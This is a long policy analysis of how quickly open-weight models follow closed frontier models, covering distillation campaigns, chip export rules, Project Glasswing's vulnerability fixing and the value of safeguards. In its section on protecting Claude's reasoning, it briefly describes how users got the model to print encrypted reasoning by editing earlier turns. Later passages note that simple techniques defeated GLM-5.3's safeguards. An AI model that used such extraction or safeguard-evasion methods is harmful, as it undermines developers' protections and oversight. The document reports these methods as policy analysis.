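Followers can try to invent better methods. DeepSeek has done this, and a shortage of chips gives a company good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of computing. But Epoch AI doubts that followers innovate more than leaders overall. Testing whether a new method works on large models takes a lot of computing power, which leaders have more of, and leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

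Copying an advance is easier than making it first. Followers read published research, hire people from leading companies and try to work out how a rival built its latest model. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a rough guess.

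Copying takes time, however. Even a follower that learned exactly how a new model worked on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own. Leaders can also learn from followers by reading what they publish and hiring their staff. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for the final training of their models, so copying evidently hasn't spared them most of the research.

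Followers can also rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

### How much does distillation help?

The most disputed way of catching up is distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

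Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns to distill Claude. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba.

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese developers' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of this practice, known as distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reached a conclusion similar to Anthropic's in November, in a joint report with the House select committee on China. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, neither the agencies' accusations nor Anthropic's figures show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall.

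Epoch AI tried to estimate the value of distillation from published experiments. In one, DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model on R1's outputs. The small model scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored only 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. So distillation can transfer a narrow skill almost completely but lose much of a model's broader ability. From this and a few similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

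Lambert thinks distillation matters less than that. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. That was enough to improve the later stages of training, but he still didn't consider distillation crucial. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference.

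Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that developers mostly use answers borrowed from other models early in training, to give their own model examples of good reasoning. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning. Lambert also thinks that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, and that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

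Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that cutting off access to American models wouldn't greatly slow Chinese developers. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that it could train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples to copy, although this was less efficient. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write worked answers, as American ones do. In Beren's view, they use Claude instead because it is much cheaper.

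Some Chinese models also outperform the models they allegedly copied. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on ten hacking tests. Z.ai must have got some of that ability from a source other than Opus 4.6, though ten tests is a small sample.

All of these sources have a stake in the issue. Anthropic sells the models that the Chinese companies allegedly copied and supports export controls on chips. Lambert and Beren build open models and have trained them on other models' outputs. Lambert's February estimate also predates the news about Alibaba. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as he assumed the others were, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

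Distillation probably shortens the lag without being the main reason that followers keep up. The scale of the campaigns shows only that distillation is useful and cheaper than the alternatives, which followers would use if they couldn't distill.

### A simple model of the lag

A small calculation shows how these influences combine. Suppose the leader improves by g points a year. The follower improves by s points a year through its own research, plus k points a year for every point it is behind, because there is more to copy when the gap is wide. The gap, D, then grows each year by

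g − s − kD

When the gap is small, the leader pulls away. When it is large, the follower gains ground. The gap settles where both improve at the same speed:

D = (g − s) / k

Dividing this by g gives the lag in years. For g, the table uses 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the recent rate of progress. The starting values of s (7) and k (1.5) are invented, and were chosen to give a lag of four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026.

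| Change from the starting values | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4 |
| k halves to 0.75 | 9.3 | 8 |
| g doubles to 28 | 14 | 6 |
| s falls to 4.2 and k to 1.2 | 8.2 | 7 |

If only the leader speeds up, the gap in points triples but the lag grows by only half. However fast the leader goes, the lag stays below 1/k, where k measures how easily followers can learn from leaders. With the starting value of k, that limit is eight months. The claim that open models stay close therefore depends mostly on k.

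It also depends on followers copying ever faster as the gap widens, and they may not have enough chips to do that. Suppose copying can add at most 10 points a year, so the follower can improve by at most 17 points a year in total. That is enough to keep up with a leader that improves by 14 points a year. If the leader improves by 28, the gap grows by 11 points every year and never levels off.

The lag also takes time to adjust. If k halved today, the lag would eventually grow to about eight months, but after a year it would have reached only about six. Measurements from late 2026 therefore show little about the effects of policies that governments or companies adopted that autumn.

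### Fewer chips

The US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip ban by renting chips overseas. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and other embargoed countries must now identify their end users. The rule also requires licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Its stated aim is to undermine the ability of Chinese and other restricted companies to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

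A chip shortage would reduce both s and k, because a follower needs computing power to copy methods as well as to invent them. If its own research slows by 40% and its copying by 20%, the lag grows from four months to seven, as the last row of the table shows.

The rule may have less effect if companies evade it or Chinese chips improve quickly. In April, before the rule, Epoch AI wrote that the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and that the longer term was harder to predict. Z.ai's Tang Jie had already said the gap might be widening.

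Chip shortages also give followers a reason to publish weights, because other companies can then run the models for customers the followers lack the chips to serve. Export controls could therefore weaken the best open models without making releases less frequent.

### Making Claude harder to copy

Anthropic has focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, because Lambert and others find that answers without it are much harder to learn from. The company sends the encrypted reasoning to customers' software, which returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing an earlier part of the conversation.

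Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that blocks this trick: the service now returns an error if someone has changed the conversation before the reasoning. For several recent models, the check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, but for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes it harder for a company to move its collected conversations to new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones.

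If leaders stopped all distillation, the effect on the lag would depend on how much of k comes from it. If a third does, k would fall to 1 and the lag would grow to six months. If a tenth does, the lag would grow by only about two weeks.

Leaders are unlikely to stop followers from training on their models' outputs entirely. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and Lambert thinks a complete block is almost impossible while companies sell access through an API. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate their defences through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Fudan University. But followers can also train on the outputs of each other's open models, so once one has trained a model on Claude's outputs and published the weights, the others can learn from that model without accessing Anthropic's servers.

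### Faster and more expensive research

Leading American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. If followers can't spend more too, they will fall further behind the leaders, and some will probably drop out.

Artzi notes that if the accusations of distillation are true, followers partly rely on research that closed developers have paid for. More spending by leaders would then help followers too, after a delay. According to the House committees, Chinese developers also have support from state investment funds and subsidised computing, which helps them withstand heavy losses. Training costs could therefore keep rising for some time before they force out the strongest Chinese followers.

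Leaders can also use their own models to speed up their research. They have more computing power to run these models, which are better than any that followers can download. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the benefit as noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

If AI-assisted research doubled the leaders' rate of progress and did nothing for followers, the lag would grow to six months and the gap to 14 points. But followers can use open models for research too, which would raise s and limit both increases.

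### Models that leaders keep to themselves

Followers can't distil a model they have no access to, though they may still learn about it from rumours or from people who change jobs. If they learn only from released models, and a leader keeps each new model to itself for h months, a follower's lag behind the leader's best model grows by h, while its lag behind the leader's *released* models stays the same. With the starting values and a three-month delay, the follower is four months behind what customers can use and seven months behind what the leader has.

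Published comparisons would show no change. If leaders later shortened the delay, open models would appear to fall behind even though the actual gap hadn't grown.

The US government also influences who gets access to frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

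Restricting a model doesn't necessarily stop followers from catching up. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits at a comparable level. That five-month gap is slightly shorter than the six to seven months Epoch AI found on cyber tests. Z.ai is unlikely to have learned much directly from a model so few people could use, though it may have learned from other Claude models.

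### One willing developer is enough

Near-frontier releases can continue even if some of the followers that keep up don't publish. Suppose six developers can train a model near the frontier, each has only a 30% chance of publishing its next one, and they decide independently. The chance that all six withhold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one release is 88%. At the same odds, the chance that all six withhold two generations in a row is about 1.4%.

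If one of the six stopped publishing for good, as Alibaba might after Qwen4-Max, the chance of at least one release would fall only from 88% to 83%.

The calculation fails if the developers' decisions have a common cause. Suppose all six are in one country, and there is a 40% chance that its government bans such releases. If it doesn't, each developer has a 50% chance of publishing. Each one's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance of at least one release falls to 59%. A ban would also probably outlast one generation of models, so the open frontier could go years without advancing.

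Having developers in a second country makes it less likely that no one releases weights. If only four of the six developers are subject to the possible ban and the other two decide independently, the chance of at least one release rises to 79%.

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax could all fall behind or stop releasing weights for the same reasons. All four answer to the Chinese government, which has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. They also depend on many of the same chips and, allegedly, on distilling the same American models. A chip shortage or better protection of Claude against distillation could weaken all four at once, even if they all still wanted to release their weights.

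### Could American developers replace them?

Meta has the strongest American open model but might not publish the next one. Several newer American developers are more committed to openness.

Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, published the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. Beam has about 500 billion parameters. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that the company trained the model over two months on several thousand high-end chips.

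In Reflection's own tests, Beam performed about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so Beam was probably about ten months behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. If Chinese releases stopped and Beam were the best open model left, open models would be several months further behind the closed frontier than they are now.

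Reflection has a good chance of improving. US export controls don't stop it from buying the best chips, and it has signed computing deals worth $7.3 billion. It also has customers who won't use Chinese models, including the US Departments of Energy and War. But investors value it at $25 billion and will eventually want a return. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* treats Reflection's first releases as a test of whether an open developer can survive on venture capital.

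Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026. It trained the base model independently but used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training, Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports. Because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, Thinking Machines could do this without breaking a closed developer's terms. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, Thinking Machines would have to find another model whose outputs it could use.

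Nvidia can afford to keep publishing for longer than either start-up, because it profits when people use more chips. Its Nemotron was the most used American open model on OpenRouter in early October and ranked sixth overall. But usage there depends heavily on price, so this doesn't show that Nemotron is close to the frontier.

American developers would therefore make a Chinese ban less damaging, but they can't yet replace what would be lost. They would also have to keep up with far better-funded companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that investors have put much less money into open-weight start-ups than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

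### Washington's plans for Chinese models

American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models since at least 2025, when the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the government had not listed any company over distillation. Z.ai is already on the list for other reasons, and it still published GLM-5.3.

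In November the administration was considering a milder step, which would make companies say on their websites if they use Chinese models (Reuters, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). It would apply to companies like Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The plan might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not affect the weights or developers' ability to train new models.

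The House committees want to go further. Their November report compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove. The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and requiring better records of which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

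Limits on American use of Chinese models could make Chinese developers slightly less willing to release weights. Releasing weights gains them customers like Airbnb, which says it runs Chinese models only through American providers. Without such customers, Moonshot would not get the share of hosting revenue it hoped to collect from American cloud companies. Its sales of hosted access elsewhere would be unaffected, so withholding weights would become relatively more attractive. The effect is probably small, because most of the world would still be free to use the models.

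A general American licensing system for weights would be more serious, because it could cover Reflection and Nvidia as well as their Chinese rivals, but courts might strike it down. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections in case they do.

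Some of the proposals would instead help open models stay close. The House committees recommend an American open-weight initiative, and Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts produced even one developer that could keep up with the leaders and wanted to publish, open releases would no longer depend so heavily on Beijing. But the US chip rule and any sanctions over distillation would push Chinese open models further behind.

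## What do safeguards on closed models achieve if open models follow months later?

Safeguards on closed models delay general access to each new level of capability by some months. In 2026 software companies used one such delay to fix hundreds of flaws, but many more were still unfixed when a comparable open model arrived. A few months can be enough to repair and update a web browser, but defences against new biological weapons could take years to build.

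### One delay or a moving barrier?

Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous at a certain level of skill and no more dangerous above it. A closed developer reaches that level first and releases its model with safeguards. Once an open model reaches the same level, people can get the skill there, so the safeguards have delayed access only once, by the lag between the two models. If general access causes $100 million of harm a month (an invented figure) and the lag is five months, the safeguards prevent $500 million of harm in total, even if the developer keeps them for another ten years.

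The result is different if danger keeps rising with capability. Suppose each month of progress adds $100 million to the harm attackers can do per month. With a five-month lag, attackers get each new capability five months late, so for as long as the lag lasts, they can do $500 million less harm every month than they could without it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. A month later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) said that models with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". If the ability to build a complete attack is the only danger that counts, Anthropic's restrictions delayed that danger by a little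 under five months and had no further benefit from September.

On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". If both models are closed and open models again take five months to catch up, anyone will be able to download a model that capable in about May 2027. Until then, people will be able to use one only under whatever safeguards its developer applies.

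How much danger each further step in capability adds also depends on defenders. If the capability gap between attackers and defenders is what matters, as in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a lag is useful at any level of capability, provided that defenders get the stronger model first and use it well.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, so they could find flaws in their code before attackers did. On 2 June, it extended access to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

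Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, said the public had to wait because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like this. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that these safeguards send certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can't complete the most dangerous ones. A small group of approved defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

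The delay therefore had two parts. For the first nine weeks, only selected organisations could use a model with Mythos-level hacking skills. For about the next eleven weeks, until GLM-5.3 became available to download, anyone could use such a model, but filters restricted access to its most dangerous abilities.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Without that pause, the weights would have come out just over four months after Mythos Preview.

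Epoch AI estimated GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months, so it may not be quite as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The safeguards on Anthropic's models may therefore still have restricted access to hacking abilities that GLM-5.3 lacked after August, even if Anthropic's models had stopped improving.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A head start does little good until defenders have found a flaw, confirmed it, told the software's maintainers, written a fix and got users to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster. Within about a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier.

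Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was slower to benefit. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

At that pace, the lag was far too short for most of the flaws to be fixed. Seventy-five fixes in the 45 days after the announcement works out to about 240 by the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic expected its existing findings to include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Another month at the same pace would have added only about 50 fixes.

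Anthropic had reasons to expect the pace to rise. Researchers customarily wait 90 days after finding a flaw before making it public, and most of these reports were still within that period. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Later counts suggest that fixing remained slow. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by Anthropic, 217 of them marked "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some findings were of little use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

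Anthropic's own figures at the end of November were higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched. The two counts evidently include different things, and both may miss fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight vulnerabilities three months after the open model came out.

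In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who was suspicious of the project from early on, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic answers that publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret, but it means outsiders have little to judge the project by until the fixes are out.

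The open-source figures probably understate what defenders gained, because companies can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. Customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker and publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners and others in Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, but the number of those that have been fixed matters more.

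### From a fix to a safe computer

A fix protects nobody until users install it. Companies often have to test an update first, in case it crashes something, and may have to shut systems down to install it. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

A published fix can even help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases in a row, at about $1,000 each, but failed against Chrome.

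Defenders can shorten this period of exposure. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release. Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. That would give maintainers less time to prepare but leave fewer flaws unfixed when the next open model appears.

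A simple formula shows when a lag is long enough. If defenders need D months from the day they get a closed model until everyone is protected, and open models arrive after L months, people are exposed for

E = D − L

months, or not at all if L is greater than D. The table uses invented values of D.

| What needs protecting | Months needed (D) | Exposure with no lag | Exposure with a 5-month lag | Exposure with a 10-month lag |
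|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Widely used open-source library | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Factory equipment that owners rarely update | 36 | 36 | 31 | 26 |

A five-month lag is already more than enough for the browser, so doubling it adds nothing. Doubling it would remove the library's exposure but still leave the factory exposed for more than two years. The factory's owners would do better to shorten D, for example by disconnecting the equipment from the internet, which protects it even from flaws that nobody has found.

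The formula assumes that defenders start work on the day the closed model appears. Only about 200 organisations were in Project Glasswing, so most of the world's organisations had to start later. The formula also assumes that attackers have to wait for an open model, but some can get access to a capable model in other ways.

### What attackers were using by November

The NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks from September 2026. It blamed widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The resellers sell unauthorized access to hosted models, so closed-model safeguards can fail before an open model catches up if they depend on developers controlling who uses their models.

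The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. That timing is only weak evidence that safeguards had limited attackers until then. The NCSC didn't attribute the rise to any one model, and older open models were also cheap and fairly capable. Attackers may instead have needed time to adopt the software.

The attacks themselves also fit that idea badly. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the attackers' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It could find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection in minutes, where before it might have gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of this.

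These attackers didn't need Mythos-level skill, so restricting Mythos Preview couldn't have stopped them. Project Glasswing couldn't have done much either, because a software company can't fix a password that one of its customers left exposed. Open models had for some time been skilled enough for such attacks.

The more advanced attacks that Anthropic worried about may still come. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of 3 November, officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the record number of flaws that software companies were fixing. The head of the NCSC expected many more incidents in the coming months. If they occur, investigators may be able to tell whether attackers used flaws that defenders had known about since the spring, which would be much better evidence of how much the delay helped.

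### Biology has no automatic update

A software company can send one fix to a billion devices, but protecting people against a new disease may require a vaccine, trials, factories and people to give the injections. The response to COVID-19 was extraordinarily fast by past standards. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first widely tested vaccines won approval that December. A year later, about half the world's people were still not fully vaccinated.

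Some defences work against many diseases. Governments can stockpile masks, monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses, improve ventilation and require companies that make DNA to check what their customers order. These measures take money and political agreement, and putting them in place on a large scale could take years. If the work starts when a closed model is released and takes five years, and a comparable open model follows after six months, people are exposed for four and a half years.

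Safeguards may be worth at least as much in biology as in software. In both fields, until defences are ready, each extra month before open models catch up removes a month of exposure. A month in which fewer people could cause a pandemic may be worth more than a year in which fewer people could steal passwords. But developers of closed models can't assume that defences will be ready by the time open models catch up.

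Biology may also be closer to the fixed-threshold case. Once a model gives a small group enough help to make a weapon that spreads from person to person, a smarter one might not make matters much worse. Then most of the harm would come from the first open model to cross the threshold, and safeguards on later closed models would add little. But a smarter model might help less skilled people or design something more lethal. We don't know which is right, and the value of the safeguards depends heavily on the answer.

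So the protections inside an open model matter more for biology than for hacking. They also vary between models. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

### Protections that stay in the weights

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training.

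Safeguards on open models have been a weak barrier in practice. In an Anthropic study, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but AISI, which has nothing to sell, also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

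*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, found that filtering the training data is harder to undo than protections added after training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without documents on dangerous biology. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text. Protections added after training failed after less than a tenth as much training.

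That is encouraging, but the models were tiny compared with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. A much stronger model might infer some of the information filtered out of its training data. Users can also supply the missing information, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

Filtering training data is harder in cybersecurity because a programmer who can find a flaw in order to fix it knows most of what an attacker needs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws. Z.ai did not intend to make it better at exploiting them, but the model more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. Removing documents about hacking would not have prevented this, since the model learned partly from its own attempts.

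Developers also have to want these protections. A filter costs money to build, and it mostly benefits people who never use the model. A follower that hopes to attract programmers with a model that is good at security work has a reason not to weaken it in that area. But few paying customers would miss most of the material on biological weapons, so developers of open models could remove it and lose little business. In biology, the protection would also last much longer than the lag between closed and open models.

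### When someone else has already released it

People who defend a release often argue that its marginal risk is small. Marginal risk is the harm people could do with the release minus the harm they could do without it, using other models, search engines and textbooks. The NCSC's account of attackers' tools suggests that a release can add to this risk without giving attackers new abilities, by making old attacks cheaper and faster.

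OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. That version was weaker in both than OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology it might have been slightly ahead of the open models already available, but OpenAI judged that it didn't substantially advance what open models could do.

Some developers have written the same idea into their rules for closed models. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall chance of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment and keep its own protections at a more cautious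 level.

A similar clause in the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. DeepSeek's release policy goes further by comparing every model with its rivals.

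There is a good case for such clauses. Filters that stop attackers also stop some students, researchers and security teams. If attackers can download a model with the same ability, a closed developer's filters mostly inconvenience honest customers. Those customers may switch to the unprotected model, which leaves the careful developer with less money and influence and makes nobody safer.

A filter on a closed model still prevents some misuse after an equally capable open model is released. Many people who would misuse a hosted model won't find an open one, rent the hardware to run it and set it up. Requests to a hosted model also give its developer a chance to notice an attack and warn the victim. A closed developer that dropped its safeguards because of GLM-5.3 would offer the same capabilities to far more people, in a form that is easier to use.

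### How small steps add up

The greater danger is that each company's release raises the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 3 points to what attackers can already do, on some scale of dangerous ability. If five developers in turn each add 3 points, every release meets the rule, but attackers gain 15 points in total, five times the limit for a single release.

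An open release can also lead closed developers to relax their filters one after another. Once the first does so, the ability is available through a convenient service as well as a download, so the next developer can argue that its own filters achieve even less. Competition makes this more likely, because the first to relax may win customers from the rest, and each has an incentive to judge that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own.

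Developers could avoid this by measuring against a fixed date instead of the latest release. If the baseline were attackers' abilities on 1 January 2026 and the limit were 10 points in total, the first three of the five models would pass and the fourth would fail at 12 points. This only works if developers share the baseline. A company that kept to it alone would hold back a model while its rivals released theirs, which is what the clauses were written to avoid.

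A closed developer can also loosen its filters gradually as open models improve. Fable 5 already sends risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could replace that model with a somewhat stronger one, so that customers get roughly the help they could download anyway, and keep the newest abilities behind the filter. This suits a danger that rises with capability, because the filter would still cover the most dangerous abilities.

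It applies less well to biology. If the risk depends on crossing one threshold, removing a closed model's safeguards could give many more people the help that only the few with the means to use an open model had before. A developer therefore has more reason to keep its safeguards in biology, even after someone else has released a comparable model.

### Does cost keep open models out of attackers' hands?

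Most criminals don't own the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3, but they can rent chips or pay a company that hosts the model. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These sums are small for attackers who expect to steal thousands of dollars.

Companies that rent out access to open models can still watch for abuse, ban customers and keep records that help the police, much as closed developers can. But every host would have to do this, because customers can move to the least careful one, and an attacker with enough money can rent bare machines and run the model themselves. The cost of running a model therefore deters casual misuse more than organised crime, and that cost falls as smaller models get better.

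Open models may also be further behind in dangerous fields than in others, as Epoch AI's figures for hacking suggest. But a long lag in one field may mean only that no follower has yet made that field a priority. A follower can set out to shorten the lag, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 specifically in cybersecurity.

### Open models for defenders

Z.ai argued that restricting Mythos Preview left out the people who most needed it. It wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced tools too, without needing permission from a few closed developers. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

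A security team with an open model can keep private code on its own machines and use the same version of the model for as long as a job lasts.

Defenders can't yet use these tools as freely as attackers, though, as Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in a blog post described in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker can let an AI model try thousands of things and ignore the failures, but a hospital that lets one change its network could lose the systems its patients depend on. Chismon thinks automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on, so he expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term.

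Open models also do most to speed up finding flaws, which is no longer the slowest step. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and a thousand small teams with GLM-5.3 could easily send them more. The models would help defenders more if those teams used them to check reports, write fixes and test updates. Closed developers could also help with this work in the months before the next open model arrives, by giving maintainers money, staff and finished patches along with the list of flaws.
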